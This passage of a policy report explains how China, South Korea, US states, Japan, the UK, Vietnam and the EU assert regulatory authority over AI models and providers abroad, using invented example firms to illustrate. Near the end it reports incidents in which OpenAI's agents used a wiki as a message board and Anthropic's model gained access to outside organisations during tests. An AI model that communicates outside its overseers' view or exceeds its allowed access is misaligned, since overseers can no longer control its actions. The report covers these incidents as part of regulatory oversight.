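- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by assigning a patent.
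- The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party.
- The ministry requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The exporter must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. It must also determine for itself whether its technology is on the list. The duty covers exports that were under way but incomplete on 16 October, so it would apply to a developer that signed a licence with a Singaporean company in September and was still delivering the software on that date. The fourth situation gives the ministry some of the flexibility that BIS has with its is-informed letters, but the ministry's notice leads to registration rather than a licence requirement.

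The announcement requires information from exporters but does not mention approval. Reports of the first registrations were less clear about this difference. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an English version in which the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests permission. The Chinese text in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reads more like a report that they had registered and then gone ahead. Still, few companies would go ahead if the ministry had queried their registration, so registration may work much like approval in practice.

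MiniMax confirmed its registration in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The registration covers open-source release and overseas licensing for some recent models and some not yet released, according to Yicai's report, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). A developer can therefore register a model before launching it. Both companies finished registering within a week of the announcement.

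### What the AI items cover

Some of the proposed controls depend on a model's training data. According to Stan, China would ban the export of large models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both terms come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Important data is a lower category, and government departments and regions draw up the detailed lists.

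A small model could therefore need a licence even if it falls far short of the draft's limits on compute, size and ranking. If a mapping company trained a small model on survey data that its regulator classed as important, the company would need permission to license the model to a customer in Thailand. It would also need good records of the sources of its training data, because the files used in training are hard to identify from the weights.

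The controls also cover know-how. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) lists training methods for large models among the subjects of the draft, so a developer could export a listed technology by sending a foreign partner its training methods, even without the weights.

Under the draft, China would ban the export of agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, and restrict the export of other agents above the performance limits described earlier. It would control tools that find software vulnerabilities less strictly than tools that write malicious code, probably because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. Other items cover the design of AI chips and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters.

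### Online use and copies abroad

In its published answers to questions about the draft, MOFCOM says that whether a Chinese company's business abroad involves a technology export depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. Under this test, use of a model through an API, app, website or subscription software service is not an export, even if the model is restricted, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad is.

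Dujuan, an invented provider in Hangzhou, has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants customers in other countries. The draft would treat its options as follows.

| How Dujuan supplies the restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on the customer's own device | Not an export |
| Copy on Dujuan's own cloud servers in Singapore | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
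| Copy on a foreign bank's servers | Export; needs an ordinary licence unless another exception applies |
| New open-weight release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights that Dujuan published before the rules | Outside the rules |

The ministry gives a company's own cloud abroad as an example of lower risk. Dujuan would still control the Singapore servers, but not the bank's copy. The ministry would also grant automatic licences for exports to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, for having chips made abroad, for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. It calls the procedure 即报即出, roughly "apply and export at once".

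If Dujuan serves a German customer from Hangzhou, it needs no licence. If it puts a copy in Frankfurt for faster answers, the exception for API use does not seem to cover the copying, because the restricted technology has then left China. The exception for lightweight versions fits the ministry's test less well, because a model on a phone is also a file that has crossed the border. The ministry's answers also set no limit on how large a "lightweight" model may be.

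China's position on remote use is close to the advice that BIS gave American cloud companies from 2009 onwards, and the opposite of the position that Lutnick took towards Anthropic in June 2026. A German company that uses Dujuan's API therefore faces less risk from the published export rules than a customer of Fable 5 did. But China's position comes from a spokesperson's answers about a draft, and it leaves distillation through the API uncontrolled.

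### Open-weight releases

MOFCOM would not control technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Future releases would count as exports and receive licences automatically, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. Dujuan would therefore be exporting its model if it published the weights, whereas Larkspur can take its model outside US export control by publishing the weights without restrictions. Only restricted technology can be licensed, so the automatic licence should not allow a developer to publish a model trained on core data, because that model would be in the prohibited category.

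Observers disagree about how this will affect Chinese open-weight models. An unnamed analyst at a Chinese brokerage told Cailian Press that the first registrations had made the route abroad clearer, and that many foreign customers had held back because they were unsure whether Chinese models were legally safe to use. The founder of a start-up with business customers abroad said that small companies had been cautious because they had to guess where the limits were. Both spoke soon after a state-linked account announced the positive news, and neither had experience of the new licensing procedure because it does not yet exist.

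*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the opposite concern, that the controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to take their models abroad when developers elsewhere want a cheaper alternative to American ones, but it finds little sign that ordinary users will lose access.

China's government has its own reasons to keep weights open. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, written before the draft, points out that Chinese government, financial and military users can run an open-weight model offline on classified data, without depending on a foreign provider that could cut them off. This explains why Beijing would want Chinese organisations to have the weights, but not why it would want foreigners to have them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI,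 wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

The next few releases will probably go ahead, since DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly and the commerce ministry has promised fast approval. Later releases are less certain. A government can only stop a release before it happens, and until now Chinese developers could publish without telling the ministry. Registration gives the ministry advance notice, and the final rules could let it withhold an automatic licence from a model it considers too valuable or dangerous.

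### Changes of ownership and the Manus case

A foreign company can also gain control of Chinese technology by buying the business that owns it. If an American fund bought a controlling stake in Dujuan, the change of control would require registration under Announcement No. 48, even if the weights stayed in Hangzhou. US law similarly regulates deemed exports, in which nothing crosses a border.

Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus at the end of that year. In April 2026 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the companies to undo the deal, Caixin reported.

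*China AI* (2026), an online digest from Agentic Phenomenology, gives the NDRC's reasons, but it is a much weaker source. By its account, the NDRC found that Manus had developed its core technology in China, that the technology involved large amounts of user data, and that the Singapore headquarters was not yet legally separate from the Chinese entities. The agency reportedly relied on the export catalogue and on China's rules for reviewing foreign investment and sending data abroad. It reportedly concluded that the parties had not followed the required procedures and might have tried to avoid them.

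If that account is right, moving a company's headquarters to Singapore does not by itself take its technology out of Chinese jurisdiction. The company would first have to export the technology lawfully, which might need a licence. China has a territorial link to work done there, so its claim is stronger than the addresses of the buyer and seller suggest. Shortly before the order, the Han Kun lawyers wrote that since 2025 regulators had increasingly looked beyond formal changes of ownership when examining transfers of core AI technology.

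Moving the staff instead of the company may not help either. The law firm Zhong Lun's newsletter *中伦e简报* (2026) reviews new State Council rules on outbound investment. The rules forbid investors to transfer prohibited technology abroad by posting technicians there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. Investors need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways. So if Dujuan opened a laboratory in Singapore and sent engineers to teach the local staff a restricted training method, it could need a licence even if the engineers took no files with them.

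### Does China claim control over products made abroad?

China has claimed such control over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced that some goods made outside China would need its permission to move between other countries. A listed magnet made in Japan could need a Chinese licence to go to Germany if Chinese rare-earth materials made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The rule also covered goods made abroad with certain Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM said it would decide case by case on exports for research into AI with potential military uses.

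A companion measure, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号* (2025), restricted the technology for mining, refining and magnet-making. It also covered goods, technology and services not otherwise controlled, if the exporter knew they would be used in rare-earth production abroad or would substantially help it. The ministry defined exporters to include Chinese citizens as well as everyone in China, so the measure could apply to a Chinese engineer living in another country.

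In November 2025, after a trade truce with the United States, China suspended both measures until 10 November 2026. This removed an immediate problem for foreign manufacturers, but the regulations on dual-use items stayed in place. Those regulations let MOFCOM make rules for goods produced abroad with Chinese materials or technology.

The AI draft contains no similar claim. MOFCOM's answers expressly exclude products made with the listed technologies, and the ministry's test concerns technology leaving China. If a Brazilian company lawfully obtained Dujuan's weights and built a translation app with them, it could sell the app in Argentina without Beijing's permission. It is less clear whether the company could pass the weights themselves to an Argentine customer. US regulations would treat that as a re-export, but neither the announcement nor the answers mention transfers between two foreign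 countries. Dujuan's licence might forbid the transfer even if Chinese rules allow it.

The two cases differ partly because MOFCOM issued the rare-earth rules under the Export Control Law, and Announcement No. 48 under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. To claim the same reach over AI, the ministry would probably have to list AI technology as a dual-use item. It has shown it is willing to make such a claim, but it would have more trouble applying it to models. A laboratory can test a magnet for rare earths, but if a developer abroad has combined a Chinese model with others or trained it further, it would be hard to say what share of the result was Chinese.

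### Services offered to the public in China

The main rules for services entering China are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's AI Act, they regulate market access, but whether they apply depends on the audience, not the model's size.

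The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a bank in Shanghai that uses a model only for its own staff, or to a research institute that never opens its model to the public. Services offered only in Hong Kong, Macau or foreign countries are also outside them. If Dujuan served only foreign customers, through an API run from Hangzhou, it would fall outside both the measures and the proposed export controls, although Chinese data and cybersecurity laws would still apply.

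Under the measures, a provider is responsible for what its model generates, as a publisher is for its content. It must also protect personal information and train on data and models from lawful sources, according to a draft listing document filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange in May 2026. The measures require it to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identified control of information as a central aim of China's early AI rules, including the draft of these measures. That aim explains why regulators supervise a public chatbot more closely than a more powerful model used inside a factory.

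A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which could describe almost any popular chatbot, must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Another draft listing document, from March 2026, summarises the 2022 rules on filing. The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, and the filing includes the provider's name, the service's type and field of use, and the provider's own assessment of the algorithm.

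The measures also apply to foreign providers. If a service from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (贾维恒 and 龙继伟, 2026), also of Han Kun, note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that a December 2025 draft on AI companions does not limit "providers" to Chinese ones and that its wording can cover services supplied from outside the country. The 2023 measures are clearer because they mention foreign services expressly.

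Larkspur has no users in mainland China, so the measures do not affect it. If it opened a Chinese-language chatbot to the public there, it would have to take responsibility for the model's political content and undergo the assessment. Otherwise, it could expect the CAC to have the site blocked. Blocking happens on networks inside China, so the CAC would not need to collect a fine in California or ask an American court for help.

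The largest American providers have not tested this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include mainland China among the places where they offer their models. Caixin reported in October 2026 that Apple, which sells phones there, would connect its Apple Intelligence features to a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen.

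## Which other governments claim authority over foreign models?

South Korea makes the broadest claim. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct anywhere in the world that affects the Korean market or people in Korea. California and New York have passed laws for the largest developers of frontier models, and neither law is limited to American companies. Japan and the United Kingdom rely mainly on cooperation.

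### Korea's clause on conduct abroad

Article 4 of the Korean Act covers acts outside the country that affect its domestic market or users, even if the provider has no office or server in Korea. Competition law uses the same basis for jurisdiction, called the effects doctrine. Lee Su-kyung (이수경, 2026), a lawyer at Hwawoo, writes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that offering a Korean-language interface or earning revenue from Korean users is enough to bring a company under the Act.

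The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* says a company could fall under the Act if its AI-driven analysis indirectly affects the Korean market, even if nobody has offered the system there. That would make the Act's territorial reach potentially broader than that of the EU's law.

The duties are narrower than Article 4 suggests, because they fall only on companies that develop and provide AI or that offer products or services built with it. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the Act excludes users, meaning those who receive such products or services. An investment fund in New York that used Larkspur's model to decide which Korean shares to sell would be a user, so it would have no duties under the Act even if its trades moved prices in Seoul.

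Larkspur itself sells to customers in South Korea, so it has to tell them in advance that its service uses generative AI. It also has to label the model's output. A machine-readable mark is usually enough, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise.

Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act's opening articles, defines this category to include systems that assess job or loan applicants and systems used in health care or energy supply. Companies that provide these systems must manage their risks, plan how to explain the results, arrange human supervision and keep records for five years.

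IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* explains that a company using another developer's AI need not take separate measures if the developer has already met its obligations. The article criticises this rule for releasing most businesses from responsibility. The rule could also put commercial pressure on foreign developers to comply. A Korean bank that built a loan-screening tool on Larkspur's model, for example, would have good reason to ask whether Larkspur had met its obligations, because that would save the bank work.

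### Who needs a representative in Korea?

Article 36 requires some providers without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative, much as the EU requires an authorised representative. The Act's Enforcement Decree sets four tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The provider's total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million).
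- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $7 million).
- Its AI products or services had an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The government has fined it for disobeying a corrective order under the Act.

The first and third tests protect all but the largest technology companies. IAPP argues that the second does too, but $7 million is a small sum for an AI company, and on the decree's wording, as Lee and Shin & Kim summarise it, the AI revenue does not have to come from Korea. Any provider that can afford to train a frontier model will probably meet that test in its first year of serious sales. The tests determine only who needs a representative, although IAPP describes them as the threshold for applying the Act abroad. A smaller foreign provider still has to label its output.

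Lee points out that the government converts foreign revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so currency movements can change the result. A company with $7 million in AI revenue would fall just short at 1,400 won to the dollar (9.8 billion won) but would need a representative at 1,450 (10.15 billion). The test for users has a delay, so a chatbot that became popular in Korea in February would not meet it until the following year.

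The representative can be a person or a company and need not be Korean, but must be able to deal with users and officials in Korean. The representative submits the provider's safety results for high-compute models, asks the government whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems, which includes checking that documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the breach as the provider's own, so Larkspur would be responsible if a Seoul law firm filed a false report on its behalf.

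### Few foreign providers have filed

By August 2026 only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its filing with the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act. Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026) reports in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that Google was correcting its application and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign providers by the end of the year to find out what was delaying them.

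It is unclear whether the phrase "without an address or place of business" covers companies with Korean subsidiaries, such as OpenAI and Google. A ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that the answer depends on who actually runs the service. If the foreign headquarters runs it, the provider may need a representative even though it has a subsidiary in Seoul. That reading makes sense because a subsidiary is a separate company and may have no control over the model. Anthropic avoided the question by naming its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea, as its representative.

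Seulgi Son of the Korean outlet DigitalToday quotes another official, who said companies were still working out how much authority to give a representative. The official said they were less concerned about the fine than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law. Some in the industry also think companies are waiting to see whether the rules change. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require providers with a Korean subsidiary to give it priority as their representative, and to keep a named contact available at all times.

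That bill fits the government's wider plan. On 6 November the national AI strategy council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. However, the council wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover.

Providers may need to appoint a representative under more than one Korean law. OpenAI has already named one under the privacy law, Son reports, but that does not count as a filing under the AI Basic Act. The competition regulator added a third requirement on 18 November. Its guidelines on e-commerce law require large overseas platforms to appoint a representative for consumer disputes and official inquiries by 21 January 2027. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) lists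 OpenAI among the companies affected.

### Korea's rule for high-compute models

Article 32 sets safety duties for providers of the largest models. The decree applies it only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use cutting-edge technology, and are likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the ministry.

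IAPP predicted that very few models would ever qualify. The fixed compute threshold is unlikely to keep the number low for long, but the other two conditions are easier to dispute. Larkspur's dense model is above the threshold, and Larkspur would struggle to deny that a leading general-purpose model uses cutting-edge technology. But if chemists were the model's only Korean users, Larkspur could argue that the model had no widespread effect on anyone's rights. Larkspur's mixture-of-experts model is well below the threshold, so it wouldn't qualify even if it met the other conditions.

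### Small fines and a grace period

The ministry can investigate suspected breaches, inspect premises, demand records and order a provider to stop. It can fine a provider up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for ignoring an order, failing to give advance notice that a service uses AI, or failing to name a representative. Lee Su-kyung notes that the decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won (about $14,000) for failing to name a representative, for the first breach and every later one.

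In her view, the rule has no light penalty for a first offence, because the fine starts close to the maximum. That may be a fair warning to a small foreign company, but a frontier provider could pay the fine out of a few minutes' revenue, and would pay no more for a tenth breach than for the first. The power to issue orders is more serious, because an order can require a change to the service.

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, so both powers are largely on hold until at least 22 January 2027. During that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations. But the duties already apply. The official who spoke to Son said the government had deferred only the punishment and was advising companies to appoint representatives now.

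### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter version the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as an entity that "trained or initiated the training of" a high-compute model. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates.

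Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties under California's law: publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue large developers for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

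The definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, so Dujuan, the invented company in Hangzhou, would fit it as well as a company in San Francisco if it had enough revenue and trained a model above the threshold. The US Constitution limits how far the law reaches. A California court can hear a case against Dujuan only if the company has some connection to the state. Selling access to Californians would usually provide one, but if Dujuan had no customers or business there, it would have a strong defence. The Supreme Court has accepted that a state's sales rules can affect how producers work elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

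New York's RAISE Act expressly covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

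Larkspur's headquarters are in California, so if it has enough revenue, SB 53 applies to it in full even though all its customers are abroad. The RAISE Act does not apply, because Larkspur trains its models in California and has no users or servers in New York, but it would apply after a single sale to a Manhattan bank.

### Attempts in Washington to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump used his existing powers to order the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

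An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House acknowledged the need for legislation in March 2026, when it sent Congress recommendations that included overriding state laws. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. That argument applies most directly to laws like SB 53, which governs how developers handle risk before and after release. It is weaker for a rule on how a local hospital uses a chatbot. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026, and a developer that ignored it in the hope of a federal override would risk a penalty.

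### Cooperation in Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. Under the Act, companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The Act sets no fines and does not require companies to appoint a representative. If a foreign provider rejected the guidance, the government could not punish it under the Act, but could criticise it publicly or use other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

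Britain has no general AI law. Jin Kwang-sung (진광성, 2026) reports in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* that the government has ruled one out, and quotes the concern that such a law would probably only block the country's access to the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement, but it cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

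The UK has power over foreign providers through older laws. Its data protection law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in Britain, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those that let users share what they generate with each other. Neither law lets officials assess whether a model could help someone break into a power grid. The UK relies on companies, most of them American, to cooperate voluntarily with such assessments.

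### A representative in Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, expressly covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in the country. If the system must be certified before use, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The law leaves the size of the fines to the government.

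### How the rules compare

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are included for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the rule | Local representative | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market | Yes, with an exception for some open-source models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| South Korea | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users | Yes, if the provider meets one of four tests | 30 million won | Yes, but fines are on hold until at least January 2027 |
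| California | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state; main duties above $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | No | None | Yes |
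| United Kingdom | No general AI law | No | None specific to AI | No |
| Vietnam | AI activities in Vietnam | For high-risk systems that need certification, unless the provider has a commercial presence | Left to the government | Yes |

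## How can a regulator enforce its rules against a provider abroad?

A regulator must be able to reach the provider's money, a person who answers for the provider, or another company that the provider depends on. EU officials can't search an office in San Francisco without American consent. American courts will not normally collect an EU fine either, because they have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and the laws under which most US states recognise foreign money judgments exclude fines. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports the same doubt about enforcement among sceptics in the European Parliament, who pointed out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe.

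### Five levers, ranked by the presence they need

The levers at the top of the table depend most on what the provider itself has in the country.

| Lever | What has to be in the country | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The provider's money, property or subsidiary | Hard to collect if the provider keeps nothing there |
| Duties on a representative | One person or company acting for the provider | The representative doesn't control the model |
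| Pressure on app stores, cloud hosts and business customers | Companies that the provider works with | The provider may find another route to users |
| Blocking | Internet access companies | Users can get around it |
| Removal from the market | Nothing, if the provider obeys | If the provider refuses, the regulator needs the other levers |

A European Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every EU country through ordinary national debt-collection procedures. Larkspur only rents its Irish servers, so nobody could seize and sell them to pay its fine. But its German customers owe it money every month, and a creditor can generally ask a court to redirect such payments. A provider with a subsidiary in Dublin is more exposed, because its shares in the subsidiary are property in Ireland.

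A representative is more useful to a regulator for getting information than for collecting fines. The AI Act provides for fines on model providers but does not mention fines on their representatives. South Korea also holds the provider responsible for its representative's breaches. If Larkspur stopped cooperating, its EU representative could hand over the documents it held and resign, but could not change or switch off the model.

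App stores are easier to reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek had failed to withdraw it or bring its data transfers into line with EU law. The EU's Digital Services Act required the two companies to assess the report, but not to agree with it. Both have large businesses in Europe, so they have little reason to risk a dispute over one app.

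A cloud host can disconnect a server, but Larkspur could then serve its German customers from Singapore. Pressuring the customers may work better. If a German bank's own regulator could punish it for using a model, the bank would probably stop using it, wherever the servers were.

Blocking a service doesn't require cooperation from the provider or its partners. EU product rules from 2019 let authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The AI Act applies those rules to AI systems, so they could cover a chatbot, but its chapter on general-purpose models contains no express power to block a model. People can often get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. This is easy for a student using a chatbot but much riskier for a company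 selling a product built on the blocked API.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Four articles of the Act set out what it can do:

- Article 91: the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for that purpose.
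- Article 93: it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101: it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission can move on to an evaluation if the information is insufficient or if its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk.

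*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows European Commission officials to ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see which tests they run. For a model in California, though, Larkspur's engineers have to grant the access. If they refuse, the Commission can fine the company but cannot go in and copy the files.

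Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. For a model behind an API, withdrawal would in practice mean refusing API calls from the EU, which Larkspur could arrange quickly. Recall also covers copies that customers already have.

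In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules. A provider might challenge this power in court because it appears in the implementing regulation, whose stated legal basis is two provisions on the procedures for evaluations and fines.

### The first requests and the recall warning

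The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the requests from the recipients' side. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties.

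The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission sent separate questions on copyright to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries.

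The Commission has confirmed that more than 30 companies received requests, but reports differ on how many were sent the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that only some developers were sent these questions, while a later Reuters report, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), gives the number as 30. Euractiv's version is more likely to be correct, because Virkkunen gave it in the week the letters went out. She later said Chinese companies had also received requests.

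According to Euractiv, if a company ignored such a letter, the Commission would send another request and could then fine the company for not replying. It can also fine a company for a false or misleading answer. A provider abroad could therefore owe up to 3% of its turnover even if the Commission never proved that its model was unsafe.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's AI agents, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Six days earlier OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier did not name a model that the Commission planned to recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says it was new for the Commission to mention recall in connection with specific incidents.

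OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because companies must file such reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

By October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their models carried out during tests. Virkkunen confirmed this in an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter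 as an investigation. The companies could be fined for the attacks themselves only if the Act covers testing before release, which is disputed.

In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from civil society groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers. The letter urges the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

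As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under the AI Act or ordered a model restricted or recalled. Four months would be very fast for a fine. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the file. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

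Staff may be a bigger constraint than procedure. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. National authorities, which supervise most AI systems that other companies build on these models, started late. Gao reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

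### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Rules were harder to enforce against DeepSeek than against OpenAI or Anthropic because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

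The companies' legal argument was weak because EU data protection law covers a foreign company that offers its services to people in the EU. A website that Europeans can open is not enough on its own for the law to apply, but DeepSeek had also offered its app in Italy's app stores.

The order only partly worked. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by 29 January, so new users could not easily install it. People who already had it could keep using it, and the website reportedly still opened in Italy after the order. DeepSeek had also published the weights of R1, the model that had made the chatbot suddenly popular. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service the day before the Garante acted, so an Italian company could use the model without sending DeepSeek any data. This access largely met the Garante's privacy concern, but it would not have helped a regulator that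 objected to the model itself.

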